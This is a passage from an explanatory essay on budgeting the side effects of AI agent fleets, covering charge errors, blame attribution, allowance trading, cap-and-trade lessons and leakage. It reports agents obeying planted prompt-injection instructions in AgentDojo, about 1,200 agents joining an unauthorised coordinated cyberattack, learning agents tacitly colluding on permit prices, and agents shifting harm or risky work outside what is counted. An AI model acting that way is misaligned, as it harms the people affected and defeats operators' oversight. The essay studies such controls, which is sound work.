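Another option is to let an authority approve extra actions after the budget runs out. Allowing 50 approvals per period restored 93% of the work after the burst and added $75,000 of exposure. The approvals go into a separate account, so the ordinary budget stays the same and the record shows that somebody accepted the extra risk. However, the simulations don't count approved losses as overdrawing, so a manager who approved every request would appear never to have overdrawn the budget.

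The length of the renewal window is harder to choose, because a short window limits bursts while a long one limits harm that builds up slowly. When a series of actions was paced to last three windows, an account that renewed in each window let through 72% of the actions. A single account for the whole period, with a limit of 1.5 times the tolerated loss, either stopped work altogether or made no difference.

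### When the charges are wrong

The account guarantees only that the charges stay within the budget. The losses can still exceed it if the charges are inaccurate, and Mohammadi and Bindschaedler tested several ways the charges could be wrong.

| Error | Runs that overdrew |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| All charges are half what they should be | 32% |
| The account treats final payments as refundable | 77% |
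| A common cause cuts average recovery from 75% to 25% | 59% |
| The same, but charges rise after 5 steps | 39% |

Halving every charge has the same effect as doubling the budget, which is why those two experiments had almost the same result. When charges were instead four times the correct amount, the agents could carry out only 5% of the purchases they proposed, measured by value. An owner will notice blocked orders the same day, but may not learn about low charges until the losses arrive. It is therefore safer to start with high charges and lower them as evidence comes in.

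The common cause is the most worrying case, because every charge was correct for an ordinary day. The alert makes the losses larger as well as making them move together, as might happen if every supplier refused cancellations at once. A full account represents about $481,000 of orders. If they all lost 75% of their value, the loss would be about $361,000, which is over the owner's limit of $250,000. If the alert only made every order lose the same share of its value, and that share varied as it does on an ordinary day, a full account would exceed the limit only 5% of the time, because each charge already covers all but the worst 5% of cases.

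Raising the charges during the burst helps only if the system reacts almost immediately. With a delay of ten steps, it did no better than a system that never reacted. The agents propose an average of 2.5 orders per step during the burst, which at $15,000 each would use about $19,500 of the budget. An account with no charges at the start of the burst would therefore be full after about 13 steps, and the agents have usually spent part of the budget on routine orders before the alert.

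Mohammadi and Bindschaedler suggest raising the charge for each further action of the same kind if the operator has declared in advance that certain actions are related, or if a program detects that many agents are proposing the same thing. They regard setting charges that account for these connections as the main unsolved problem.

The simulation assumes that agents respond to a shared trigger in the same way. To check this, Mohammadi and Bindschaedler analysed 38,452 recorded runs from two public benchmarks. In τ-bench, agents use tools to help users, and the analysis treated repeated attempts at the same task as a fleet. Which external effect occurred, such as a payment or a deletion, depended far more on the task than on the individual agent. AgentDojo tests whether agents obey instructions planted in the material they read. Each planted instruction they examined caused the same external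 effect in at least 48% of runs, and the average was 84%. The agents worked separately and nobody measured losses, so the records support the assumption that agents act alike but do not show whether recovery also fails for all of them at once.

Agents can also spread a trigger among themselves. Franco and Gershenson describe the hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face that METR investigated in August 2026. One agent opened an unauthorised message board, where about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 90% of the agents active on the board took part in a coordinated cyberattack, even though they recognised it was outside their task. An account that treated each agent's actions as independent would badly underestimate this risk.

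### Charging a joint effect to individuals

When three agents take down the web shop together, the company can deduct the outage from its shared account without deciding who was at fault. But it also has to charge the agents' own accounts, and perhaps retrain some of them. Rustagi and Saisubramanian's method, RECON, divides a joint penalty according to how much each agent could have reduced it by acting differently while the others did the same as before. Apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the formula is

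*b*ᵢ = ½(*R*max + *R* − *R*ᵢ)

blame for agent *i* = *R* × *b*ᵢ ÷ Σ *b*

where *R* is the joint penalty, *R*ᵢ is the lowest penalty that agent *i* could have achieved on its own, *R*max is the largest possible penalty, and the sum runs over all the agents. The method changes only the features that cause the harm. For robots in a corridor, it compares carrying a large shelf with carrying a small one, and leaves their positions alone.

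Suppose an outage has the largest possible penalty, 30 units. Three agents each restart one of the three machines while a fourth reads logs.

| The shop goes down when | Blame for each agent that restarted a machine | Blame for the agent that read logs |
|---|---|---|
| all three machines are down | 8.6 | 4.3 |
| at least two machines are down | 7.5 | 7.5 |

Any of the three agents could have prevented the outage by waiting in the first case, but none could have prevented it alone in the second. A simpler rule, which charges each agent for the harm it could have prevented, would deduct 90 units in the first case and nothing in the second. RECON always divides 30 units, which makes it more suitable for an account.

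But the formula also assigns blame to the agent that only read logs, because the *R*max term gives every agent a share. This matters little if the operator only wants to rank the agents and retrain those with the most blame, which is how Rustagi and Saisubramanian choose which robots to update. An operator that uses the formula to charge agents should first leave out those whose actions had nothing to do with the harm.

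In three simulated settings, including the warehouse, RECON reduced joint penalties more than two other methods did, although only half of the robots changed their plans. In a test with two real robots making deliveries in a room, the robots encountered side effects in 40.33% of states when they ignored them, and in 38.86% and 46.83% with the other two methods. After training with a version of RECON that also estimates penalties for new situations, they encountered side effects in 10.33% of states. The layout of the room made some side effects unavoidable.

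These tests relied on a central monitor that already had the penalty for every combination of actions, and on robots whose tasks did not depend on what other robots did. Server agents often depend on each other's work, and nobody has a complete list of the combinations that cause trouble.

Blame is harder to assign among language-model agents because they pass information to one another in long conversations. One agent may misread a correct result, and others may then repeat the mistake. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) compared eight methods for finding the agent and the step responsible for a failed task, using 1,228 failed runs. The best method identified the right agent 66.8% of the time and the right step 57.6% of the time, averaged over five sets of runs. On one set of naturally occurring failures, it identified the right step in only 31% of runs.

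A company that relied on this method would charge the wrong agent about a third of the time, and side effects may be even harder to attribute. Each benchmark run has one recorded culprit, whereas *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that some outcomes have no single point of failure. The shared account loses the same number of units whoever was responsible, but a wrong charge to an agent's own account could stop a careful agent and leave a careless one with units to spend.

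### Budgeting for broken rules

Some harms are easier to define as broken rules than as losses. For example, a bank may forbid its traders to see what its advisers know about pending deals. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) proposes a budget for the number of tasks in which agents break such rules. Before each action, a program estimates the probability that the action would break each rule, given what the agent has already done and a shared record of what other agents have done. The bank's program could then stop an advisory agent that has read confidential deal data from passing a task to a trading agent, even though reading the data and passing on the task are each allowed on their own.

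The program combines the estimates into one score:

*v* = 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)(1 − *p*₃)…

If an action has a 10% chance of breaking one rule and a 20% chance of breaking another, the score is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 28%. The company tries to get the most value from its agents while keeping the expected sum of the tasks' final scores within a budget *B*. If *B* is 0.1, the company accepts an average of 0.1 rule-breaking tasks at any moment.

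A limit on the average doesn't distinguish between separate accidents and a shared failure. A hundred tasks with a score of 0.1% each would use exactly this budget. If they fail independently, there is about a 10% chance that at least one breaks a rule. If their failures all depend on the same flaw, there is a 0.1% chance that all hundred break one together. A company that could cope with one violation but not a hundred would need an additional limit.

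The proposal is conceptual, and Kaptein and colleagues report no experiments. They also leave several decisions to the operator, including which tasks to stop when the fleet's total impact reaches the limit. An operator could stop the least valuable tasks, the riskiest agents or the latest arrivals, or let agents compete to buy what is left of the budget.

They also do not settle how to count violations by subagents. If a violation counts towards the scores of both the subagent and its parent, one mistake may count against the budget twice. If it counts only towards the subagent's score, a parent can protect its own score by delegating its risky work.

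The largest gap is that no one has checked whether the probabilities are accurate. A score of 0.7 should mean that 70% of such actions break a rule, but checking this would take many records with violations marked by people, and Kaptein and colleagues say that too few exist. Their example software treats its scores as severity ratings instead. Small errors also accumulate as a company adds rules. With twenty rules and an estimate of 3% for each, the combined score is 46%, which could block an action that no single rule would have stopped. Until someone checks the estimates against real violations, a company that sets *B* to 0.1 can't know how many violations it is accepting.

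## Handing out and trading allowances

A company that knows how much an extra unit of impact is worth to each task can divide the budget itself, as it did when it gave 70 units to task A and 30 to task B. But often only the people or agents doing the work know those values. If they can buy and sell allowances, they can reach the same division without telling anyone what those values are.

### How trade lowers the cost of a cap

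Suppose the company gives 50 units to each task's team and lets the teams trade for money. An extra unit is worth 5 to task A's team and 1 to task B's, so both gain if B's team sells a unit to A's at any price between 1 and 5. They keep trading until an extra unit is worth 3 to each, which happens when task A has 70 units and task B has 30. If each unit sells for 3, task A's team pays 60 for 20 units, and each team ends up 20 better off.

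The teams would end up with the same division if one of them started with all the units, or if both had to buy them from the company. In every row of this table, task A uses 70 units, task B uses 30, and the gains add up to 590.

| Who gets the units first | Gain for task A's team | Gain for task B's team | Company's income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 to each team | 395 | 195 | 0 |
| All to task A's team | 545 | 45 | 0 |
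| All to task B's team | 245 | 345 | 0 |
| The company sells them all at 3 | 245 | 45 | 300 |

A team that gets its units free still has a reason to save them, because it can sell unused units for 3 each. Who gets the units first affects only how the money is distributed.

Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that if bargaining costs nothing, people will agree on the same use of a resource whoever holds the rights to it. Montgomery put the idea in mathematical form for pollution permits in *Markets in licenses and efficient pollution control programs* (1972). Hahn and Stavins call it the independence property in *The Effect of Allowance Allocations on Cap-and-Trade System Performance* (2011). This property lets politicians set a cap to protect the environment and then hand out the allowances to win support, without making the cap more expensive to meet.

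### When the first owner matters

Hahn and Stavins write that the independence property can fail if trading is costly, a firm is large enough to move the price, firms don't minimise their costs, or future allowances depend on what firms do now. They found support for the property in some emissions markets but not all.

In the example, suppose each trade takes staff time worth 2 per unit. The teams stop trading once the gap between their values falls to 2. If they start with 50 units each, task A ends with 60 and task B with 40. If task A's team starts with all 100, it keeps 80. The starting split now affects who causes the harm, and some worthwhile trades never happen.

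Researchers have tested the property in Southern California's RECLAIM market for air pollution. Fowlie and Perloff (2004), in *The Effect of Pollution Permit Allocations on Firm-Level Emissions*, found that firms with more permits emitted more, especially if trading was costly for them. But the programme had based permits on past emissions, so a firm with a dirty plant would have had more permits and more pollution anyway. Their later study avoided this by comparing firms that the programme had randomly assigned to two permit cycles. According to J-PAL's *Distributing Pollution Rights in Cap-and-Trade Programs in the United States*, one group received 15% more permits in the first half of each year, and Fowlie and Perloff detected no difference in emissions. The estimates were too imprecise to rule out an effect large enough to matter.

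In *Coase and Cap-and-Trade*, Zaklan (2023) studied power producers before and after the EU changed how it allocated allowances. Producers that lost free allowances bought more on the market, and their emissions didn't depend on how many they had been given. Small emitters seem to have been an exception. A 2021 version of the paper attributed this to the cost of trading, and the published version adds that small firms may not have made the most profitable choice. These firms emit too little to change the result for the whole sector.

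Software agents can exchange offers within milliseconds, so trading should take them little effort. But an agent instructed to stay within its allowance may never consider buying more, and would then behave like the small emitters. Nobody has tested the independence property on agents that trade allowances for side effects.

### Four ways of handing out allowances

The table shows what the two teams would receive under four common rules. Under the last rule, the company grants 0.1 units for each of 600 folders moved and 0.05 units for each of 800 accounts closed.

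| Rule | Task A | Task B | What teams might do to gain from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to use before the budget existed | 62.5 | 37.5 | cause more impact beforehand, if they expect the rule |
| Equal shares | 50 | 50 | split one team into two |
| Auction | 70 | 30 | bid too little, if there are few bidders |
| In proportion to output | 60 | 40 | pick easy jobs, or split one job into several |

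The EU has tried most of these. It gave away most of its allowances in the first years, in amounts that Marchioro describes as generous in *Carbon Permits Plant Emissions and Industry Dynamics*. I4CE's *Free allocation in the European Emissions Trading System (EU ETS)* explains that from 2013 to 2020, the EU calculated free allowances from a benchmark, which is a target for emissions per unit of product. It multiplied the benchmark by the plant's past output, then scaled the result down to fit the total available for free allocation. A steelworks that emitted twice the benchmark therefore got no more free allowances than one that met the benchmark and had the same past output, and it had to buy the rest of what it needed.

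A company could set a benchmark of 2 units of impact for moving a database. A team that used 4 would have to buy 2, and a team that used 1 could sell the unit it saved. This rewards careful work without rewarding past harm, but someone has to choose a benchmark for every kind of job, and jobs with the same name can differ greatly in difficulty.

Free allowances are also hard to take away. According to an undated summary by the Berlin School of Economics, the EU was still giving away close to half of its cap, mainly so that industry wouldn't move abroad. In June 2026, EU countries approved updated benchmarks only as part of a compromise in which the Commission promised to review its method and give industry more free allowances (Makuch, 2026, *EU countries back controversial ETS benchmark update after concessions*). A month later, the Commission proposed to keep giving out free allowances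 after 2030. Industries protected by the EU's carbon border levy would keep some until 2038, according to Xinhua's *EU proposes ETS reform to ease industry's decarbonization burden* (2026). The cap would also fall more slowly, by 3.7% a year from 2031 and 1.7% a year from 2036, compared with 4.4% from 2028. CNA's *EU reforms carbon market under pressure from industry* (2026) attributes the changes to lobbying by companies. By November, the EU was weakening the reform, according to Euronews' *EU climate ambitions under threat as carbon market reform is softened* (2026).

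Free allowances can also distort the choice of technology. *Permit allocation rules and investment incentives in emissions trading systems*, an OECD working paper, points out that investors compare total profits, so giving free permits to a gas plant but not to a wind farm favours the gas plant. Similarly, suppose a team can edit a live database, which uses 20 units, or work on a copy, which uses none but costs 50 more in computing. At a price of 3 per unit, the 20 units are worth 60, so the team should work on the copy. If the company gives 20 free units to any team that edits live databases, the team will edit the live one instead.

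### Why recent use is a bad guide

Basing each month's allowance on the previous month's use seems fair to teams with a lot of work, but it pays them to cause harm. If a team gets back a fraction *r* of the units it uses, and the price stays the same from month to month, then using a unit really costs it

net price = price × (1 − *r*)

Suppose task B's team gets 80% of its use back as next month's allowance, and task A's team gets whatever is left of the 100 units. At a market price of 5, a unit costs task B's team only 1, so it uses 50 units. Task A's team pays the full 5 and also uses 50. Total value falls from 590 to 550 because task B's team does work worth as little as 1 per unit in order to earn future allowance.

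If both teams get 80% back and the total stays at 100, the price rises to 15. Both teams then face a net price of 3 and divide the units 70 to 30, as before. The rule does less damage here, although a manager who saw a price of 15 might wrongly conclude that the budget was much too small. If the company also raised the total whenever use rose, the budget would no longer limit the harm. At a price of 3, the net price would be 0.6, and the teams would want 94 and 54 units, or 148 in total.

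Agents could exploit such a rule more easily than a power station could, because a power station has to burn fuel to raise its emissions, whereas a server agent can restart an unused machine a hundred times in an afternoon. The company should therefore either sell the units or base free allowances on completed work that a person asked for, or on a period that ended before anyone knew about the rule.

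### Dividing the carbon budget among countries

Countries face the same choice over the remaining carbon budget, but no government above them can impose a rule. Countries with high emissions benefit if shares follow current emissions, and populous countries with low emissions benefit if every person gets an equal share. Raupach, Davis and colleagues (2014), in *Sharing a quota on cumulative carbon emissions*, combine the two:

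country's share = (1 − *w*) × its share of current emissions + *w* × its share of world population

The weight *w* runs from 0 to 1. The United States produces roughly 13% of the world's carbon dioxide from fossil fuels and has 4% of its people, and India produces about 8% and has 18%. Applied to a budget of 130 billion tonnes, the formula gives these amounts:

| | *w* = 0 (current emissions) | *w* = 0.5 | *w* = 1 (equal per person) |
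|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 17 billion tonnes | 11 billion | 5 billion |
| India | 10 billion | 17 billion | 23 billion |

The United States emits about 5 billion tonnes a year, so an equal share per person would last it about a year. Other proposals also count past emissions, or assign larger cuts to richer countries. The United States has produced about a quarter of all the carbon dioxide ever emitted from fossil fuels, so if past emissions counted, it would already have far exceeded its share.

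If countries could trade freely, the choice of formula would have little effect on where emissions were cut, but at €50 a tonne it would be worth about €600 billion to the United States alone. So each country has good reason to argue for the formula that suits it. If the United States claimed 17 billion tonnes under one formula and India claimed 23 billion under the other, they would take 40 billion together, but either formula applied to both would give them less than 29 billion. Under the Paris Agreement each country sets its own target, so nothing makes the targets add up to the budget. Companies whose agents share a payment network could have the same problem, unless the network's operator has the power to choose a rule.

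### A price that moves no money

When one company owns all the agents, it can use a price only to calculate how much each agent should get. Ono and Williams do this in *Market-based Risk Allocation for Multi-agent Systems* (2010), using a method called Market-based Iterative Risk Allocation. In their example, a water tanker and a reconnaissance aircraft are fighting a forest fire. If either crashes, the mission fails, and the operator accepts a 0.1% chance of that. Flying low is riskier but helps both aircraft do their jobs better. The tanker gains more from it, so it should take most of the risk.

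As in Progressive Risk Vesting, the separate chances add up to an upper limit on the chance of any crash, so the operator can treat 0.1% as a supply of risk to divide between the aircraft:

1. A central program announces a price *p* per unit of risk.
2. Each agent finds the plan that minimises its own cost plus *p* times its risk, and reports how much risk that plan takes.
3. The program adds up the reports. It raises the price if the agents want more risk than the limit allows, and lowers it if they want less.
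4. The program and the agents repeat this until demand equals the limit. If the agents want less than the limit even at a price of zero, the price stays at zero.

At the final price, a little more risk would lower every agent's cost by the same amount, so moving risk from one agent to another can't lower the total cost.

The two server tasks show how quickly this can work. Their combined demand is 160 units at a price of 0 and 60 units at a price of 5. A straight line between those points reaches 100 units at a price of 3. When the program tries 3, demand is 70 units for task A and 30 for task B, so the search ends because the total is 100.

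Economists usually model such a search by changing the price in proportion to the gap between supply and demand, but this can be slow, and the price may never settle. Ono and Williams instead use Brent's method, a standard way to find where a curve crosses zero. It combines straight-line guesses like the one above with repeatedly halving the range of possible prices. They timed it on ten random problems of each size, and the table gives the average times in seconds.

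| Method | 2 agents | 4 agents | 8 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brent's method | 6.4 | 18.1 | 37.5 |
| One central calculation | 13.9 | 63.8 | 318.5 |
| Price changes in proportion to the gap | 80.6 | 540.5 | 797.8 |

With eight agents, Brent's method was more than eight times as fast as planning everything centrally. The times come from simulations in which the agents calculated in parallel, and exclude the time spent sending messages.

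The method needs total demand to change smoothly with the price. The database conversion from an earlier example breaks this condition because it brings 300 for 60 units and nothing for fewer. Its agents want 60 units at any price up to 5 and none above that. With tasks A and B included, total demand drops from 120 to 60 as the price passes 5, so no price makes it equal 100. The method also assumes that one agent's plan doesn't restrict another's, which isn't true when agents restart machines that back each other up.

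### Learning which agent should give way

Ono and Williams charge each agent for its own risk. Sometimes an operator can measure only the total, such as how far a group of buildings exceeds an electricity limit. It could penalise every agent equally for that total, but giving way may disrupt some agents' work much more than others'. *Who Bears the Burden?* (Cao, Fu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two delivery robots at a narrow corridor, only one of which is carrying an urgent package. Either can prevent a collision by waiting, so the one without the urgent package should wait.

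Their method is called Lagrangian Responsibility Allocation, or LiRA. During training, agent *i* receives

own reward − *N* × λ × ρᵢ × shared cost

where *N* is the number of agents, λ is a common price and ρᵢ is the agent's share of the penalty. The shares add up to 1. The price rises when the shared cost is above its limit and falls when it is below. If all the shares are equal, *N* × ρᵢ is 1 and every agent simply faces the price λ.

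Cao and colleagues prove that, in games with suitably smooth and regular rewards and costs, adjusting the shares can change the agents' total reward while the shared cost stays exactly at its limit. Neural networks don't meet the proof's conditions, so LiRA finds the shares by trial. It pauses training, makes several copies of the agents and trains each copy a little further. It uses the results to estimate which change in the shares would raise the total reward. It then discards the copies, adjusts the shares and resumes the real training.

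In four simulated tasks, LiRA's average total reward was higher than with equal shares:

| Task | Agents | Reward, equal shares | Reward, LiRA | Shared cost, LiRA | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling buildings | 3 | −16,870 | −14,510 | 28.73 | 28.76 |
| Restocking shops (tighter of two limits) | 400 | −596 million | −591 million | 21.3 million | 20.35 million |
| Harvesting a common resource | 7 | 42.7 | 50.3 | 36.8 | 68 |
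| Driving | 4 | 49.7 | 64.3 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

The largest gain, 29%, was in driving, but the gain there over a method that learns a separate price for each agent was only 5%. The restocking agents still exceeded one of their limits, though by less than with equal shares. The harvesting agents used more of their allowance but came nowhere near exhausting it, so their gain is weak evidence about sharing a scarce budget.

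The cooling task is the best test because the total stayed almost the same. LiRA gave the largest shares to two buildings that had been running too cold. They cooled less, which saved electricity and made the occupants more comfortable. Better-trained agents might have done that without any penalty. The result also depended on the settings. When Cao and colleagues trained the copies for three updates instead of two, the average reward fell to −18,130, worse than with equal shares. Each average covers only three training runs, or six for driving, and individual runs differed widely.

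Unequal shares wouldn't help with tasks A and B, which affect each other only through the budget. A common price of 3 already gives the best division. LiRA is more promising when one agent's actions change another's reward, or when training has left some agents performing badly.

*SafeDiSTL* (Zheng, Singh and Mangharam, 2026) instead divides a shared penalty according to how strongly each agent's actions influenced the violation. In simulations of robots carrying a load together, its method completed the task safely 1.6 to 5.1 times as often as other methods with the same constraint. But two agents can influence a violation equally and differ in how much they would lose by avoiding it. Of the two robots at the corridor, for example, only one has a package that can't wait.

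### When the agents have different owners

So far the agents have told the truth about what they want. Agents with the same owner usually have little reason to lie, unless the owner trains each one only on its own task. But if tasks A and B belong to rival companies whose agents use the same payment network, and the network sells allowances for 100 units of disruption a month, each company has a reason to lie, because it pays real money and gains by lowering the price.

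Suppose task A's agent understates its demand and asks for only 47 units. The price has to fall to about 0.7 before task B's agent will take the rest. Task A's owner gets less work done but pays so little that its net gain rises from 245 to 327. The total value of the work falls from 590 to about 537.

A seller, by contrast, can hold units back to raise the price. If task A's agent owns all 100 units, it does best to sell 20 at a price of 4 instead of 30 at 3. It gains 15, task B's owner loses 25, and 10 units go to less valuable work.

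*The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning* (Ng, Yang-Zhao and Cadogan-Cowper, 2025) surveys ways to give agents an incentive to report honestly. The main one is the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism. Each agent reports how much it values every possible outcome, the mechanism chooses the outcome with the highest total, and each agent pays the amount by which its presence reduces the others' total value. If both companies are honest, task B's agent gets 30 units, which are worth 135 to it. This lowers task A's value from 500 to 455, so task B's agent pays 45 and gains 90 overall. If it claimed that its first unit was worth 12 instead of 6, it would get 60 units, which are worth 180 to it. But task A's value would fall to 320, so it would pay 180 and gain nothing.

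Ng and colleagues extend this to agents that learn and plan ahead. Each agent then does best by being honest, as long as the others are honest too. Ng and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can force the mechanism on powerful agents outside a platform built for it. A payment network could at least turn away agents that refuse to take part.

Honest bidding can also break down when agents learn to cooperate. Ng and colleagues simulated two oil refineries that bid for 15,000 pollution permits a day, in five lots. The highest bidder won each lot and paid the other's bid. When each refinery simply bid what a lot was worth to it, they paid about $750 per permit on average. Ng and colleagues then let both learn by trial and error, with three different goals:

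| What each refinery learned to maximise | Average price per permit |
|---|---|
| Its own profit | about $100 |
| The profit of both together | $0 |
| Its own profit minus the other's | about $550 |

The refineries never exchanged messages and saw only how many permits each had won. The price of zero is not surprising, since the designers had rewarded the refineries for joint profit. The $100 price is more worrying for anyone who wants to auction allowances to learning agents, because the refineries that paid it were pursuing only their own profit. The cap held in every case, so collusion added no pollution, but it reduced the seller's income and made the price useless as a guide to how scarce the permits were.

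The initial allocation can make it harder for a large holder to move the price. Liski and Montero (2008), in *Market Power in an Exhaustible Resource Market*, study permits that firms can save for later. A large firm can push up the price only if it starts with more permits than it would use in a competitive market. If it starts with fewer, it has to buy, and it can't hold the price down for long because small firms would keep their permits and wait for the price to recover. This is a reason to use auctions, which make every large user a buyer. In the American sulphur market, the four largest holders received 43% of the permits in the first five years, but they needed even more later, so by this reasoning their allocation gave them no market power.

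The result depends on whether holders can save unused units. If units expire every month, small holders can't wait for a better price, so a large buyer can hold the price down, as task A's agent did above.

### Harm that collects in one place

A tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet equally wherever it comes from, but most side effects fall on particular people. Suppose task A's side effects fall on the accounting department and task B's on sales, and task A buys some of task B's allowance. The burden on accounting rises from 50 units to 70, although accounting had no say in the sale.

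This can make trade harmful on balance. The figures below assume that a department that suffers *x* units is harmed by 0.06*x*², because its staff fall further and further behind.

| | Task value | Harm | Value minus harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No trade (50 and 50) | 550 | 300 | 250 |
| Free trade (70 and 30) | 590 | 348 | 242 |
| Trade, with at most 60 units per department | 580 | 312 | 268 |

With a ceiling for each department, the teams can still make the most valuable trades.

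Economists noticed early on that ordinary permits don't protect particular places. One remedy is a separate permit for each place pollution reaches. Atkinson and Tietenberg (1982) object that an authority monitoring *N* places would have to run *N* markets for each pollutant, and that a single chimney might need permits from several of them. Montgomery describes a simpler system with one kind of emissions licence, but Krupnick and Oates point out that it reaches the cheapest solution only from certain starting allocations, which may not exist, so it lacks the independence property. Running several local markets also isn't always worthwhile. In one example, Hahn (1981) found that it saved very little.

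Bookkeeping is easy for agents because a program can check several accounts before each action. But dividing a market into many small ones leaves few traders in each, which makes it easier for one of them to control the price, a problem that a ceiling for each department avoids.

Evidence on whether trade concentrates harm in practice is mixed. Cushing and colleagues (2018) studied the first years of California's carbon market and found that the neighbourhoods where emissions rose were poorer than those where they fell. Hernandez-Cortes and Meng (2023) compared regulated plants with unregulated ones and concluded that the market narrowed the pollution gap between disadvantaged areas and others. The findings differ partly because emissions near a plant can rise for reasons unrelated to trade, and only the second study had a comparison group to account for them. An agent operator would need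 a similar comparison and should not rely on complaints, because the people who suffer most may be the least likely to complain.

### Selling a right to do harm

Some critics object to trade even if it leaves nobody worse off. In a 1997 newspaper article, *It's Immoral to Buy the Right to Pollute*, the philosopher Michael Sandel argued that a fine expresses disapproval and a fee does not. Once a factory can buy permission to pollute, its owners may stop regarding pollution as wrong. Sandel also worried that rich countries would pay others to cut emissions and lose any sense of a shared duty.

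Some evidence suggests that prices can have this effect. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine Is a Price*, studied day-care centres in Israel where parents sometimes collected their children late. When several centres introduced a small fine, more parents came late, and they kept coming late after the centres dropped the fine. Apparently the parents had come to see lateness as something they could pay for.

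Defenders of trade reply that any cap above zero already permits some harm, and trade only changes who causes it. Because trade makes a cap cheaper to meet, a government may also be willing to set a lower one. The day-care centres had no cap on lateness. With a fixed total of allowances, one parent could come late only if another gave up an allowance. A cap therefore answers the worry that total harm will rise, but not Sandel's point about attitudes. A change in attitudes could also weaken support for lowering the cap later.

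An agent has no sense of civic duty by default, but developers train models to avoid causing damage. A model that is told a deletion uses 3 units of its allowance might stop looking for a way to avoid the deletion. No published experiment has tested this. The teams that run the agents could react as the parents did, and accept a lost invoice because it was deducted from the allowance. An operator can guard against both by requiring agents to choose the less harmful of two equally good plans even when they have units to spare, and to repair any damage they can.

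Trading also fails to compensate the people harmed by side effects. When task B's team sells units to task A's team, the accountant whose invoices are lost gets nothing. If the company auctions the units instead, it can use some of the income to compensate the people its agents disturb.

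## Leakage: harm that moves to where it is not counted

When one team sells part of its allowance to another, harm moves between the teams, but the company's account still records it. Harm can also leave the account, as when the server agent asks a colleague to delete the invoices. Economists call it leakage when limiting harm inside the account causes harm to rise outside it. They have mostly studied leakage in climate policy, because countries with emissions limits trade with countries that have none.

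### The leakage rate

Economists express leakage as a share of the cut:

leakage rate = rise in harm outside ÷ cut in harm inside

Suppose a new budget makes the agents cut their impact from 140 units a month to 100. To get their work done, the teams buy more from outside services, which cause 12 more units of harm a month than before. The account shows a cut of 40 units, but total harm falls by only 28, so the leakage rate is 12 ÷ 40, or 30%.

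The rate depends on how the agents made the cut. If they work more carefully, for example by checking links before they move a folder, no work moves and nothing leaks. If they drop jobs, then

leakage rate = share of the dropped work that others do × harm the others cause, relative to agents doing the same work

If others pick up a fifth of the dropped work and cause 1.5 times as much harm with it, the rate is 0.2 × 1.5, again 30%. If they pick up all of it, the rate is 150%, and the budget has increased the total harm. The rate can also be negative, for example if other departments copy the agents' more careful methods.

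An agent that only tries to stay within its limit has no reason to prefer reducing harm to moving it where it is not counted. At a shadow price of 3, the agent gains from avoiding a one-unit charge in any way that gives up less than 3 units of task value, and hiring an outside service may reduce task value less than checking every link.

### How emissions leak

*Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, 2026) reviews 64 studies and distinguishes several channels of leakage. The best known is competition, where a carbon price raises a steelworks' costs, so customers buy more steel from abroad and the owner may eventually build the next plant there. Leakage also occurs through fuel prices, because when regulated firms burn less coal and gas, world prices fall and firms elsewhere burn more. Technology usually lowers emissions elsewhere, because cleaner methods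 developed for regulated firms spread to others. Emissions can also leak within one country, for example when a scheme covers only large firms and production shifts to smaller, dirtier ones.

Across 25 economic modelling studies, estimates of the leakage rate ranged from −8% to 90%, with an average of 27%. Estimated leakage was about 4.7 percentage points lower for every additional 10% of world emissions that a scheme covered. In one model, leakage through competition fell from 28% to 3% if China joined the EU's effort. Measures against leakage lowered the estimates by about 9 percentage points but did not eliminate leakage.

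Studies of firms' actual behavior have found less leakage. Chen and colleagues averaged the results of these studies. Their averages show the direction of an effect and how certain it is, but they are not leakage rates.

| Where researchers looked for leakage | Average effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| International trade in goods | 0.03 | −0.03 to 0.09 |
| Electricity trade between US states | 0.22 | −0.03 to 0.46 |
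| Transfers between plants of the same firm | 0.04 | −0.02 to 0.10 |
| Investment | 1.07 | 0.54 to 1.59 |

Only the effect on investment is clearly different from zero. The effect on trade is weak partly because most of these studies cover the early years of the EU's market, when industry received generous free allowances. Studies of individual firms or sectors also can't detect leakage through world fuel prices.

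Broader trade data suggest that leakage is usually small but sometimes large. *How different climate policies affect carbon leakage through trade* (Hemmerlé, Kruse and Pisu, 2025) estimates leakage rates for 14 manufacturing sectors in 49 countries. The median was about 3% but the average was 14%, because small open economies and industries such as basic metals had much higher rates. Another OECD working paper, *Carbon prices, emissions and international trade*, estimates that leakage through trade offset about 13% of the domestic emissions cuts at cement and steel plants.

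A policy can succeed even if it causes some leakage. When several north-eastern US states capped emissions from power stations, they imported more electricity from gas plants in neighbouring states. Emissions from those plants rose, but the plants could still replace dirtier coal power. Similarly, a server team that passes a job to a more careful outside service causes some leakage but reduces total harm.

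The weak effect on trade in goods is poor evidence about agents, because a steelworks is hard to move while an agent can hire another service within seconds. Investment leakage is a closer comparison, and Chen and colleagues report that it was stronger in industries that can relocate easily. In China's pilot markets, regulated firms shifted emissions to unregulated sister firms even though the average carbon price was only about $5 a tonne. Nobody has measured the leakage rate of an impact budget for agents.

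### Free allowances and the charge on imports

The EU's free allowances, which are meant to keep industry from moving abroad, still make up 43% of the total, according to *Q&A* (Dwyer, 2026), an explainer for the climate news site Carbon Brief. In some industries, the EU is now replacing them with a charge on imports, the carbon border adjustment mechanism.

The charge took effect on 1 January 2026. Anyone who imports at least 50 tonnes of covered goods in a year must declare the emissions from making them and hand in certificates, according to ICAP's *EU CBAM enters compliance phase and outlines path ahead*. The certificate price follows the price of EU allowances. For imports in the first quarter of 2026, it was €75.36 a tonne, according to the European Commission's *Price of CBAM certificates*.

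Importers get a deduction that matches the free allowances EU producers still receive. In simplified form,

certificates per tonne of goods = emissions per tonne − benchmark × share of free allocation left

Suppose that making a tonne of imported steel emits 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide and the benchmark is 1.5. In 2026, EU steelworks keep 97.5% of their free allowances, so the importer needs 2 − 1.5 × 0.975, or about 0.54 certificates, which cost roughly €41. Once the free allowances are gone, the importer will need 2 certificates, or about €151 at the same price.

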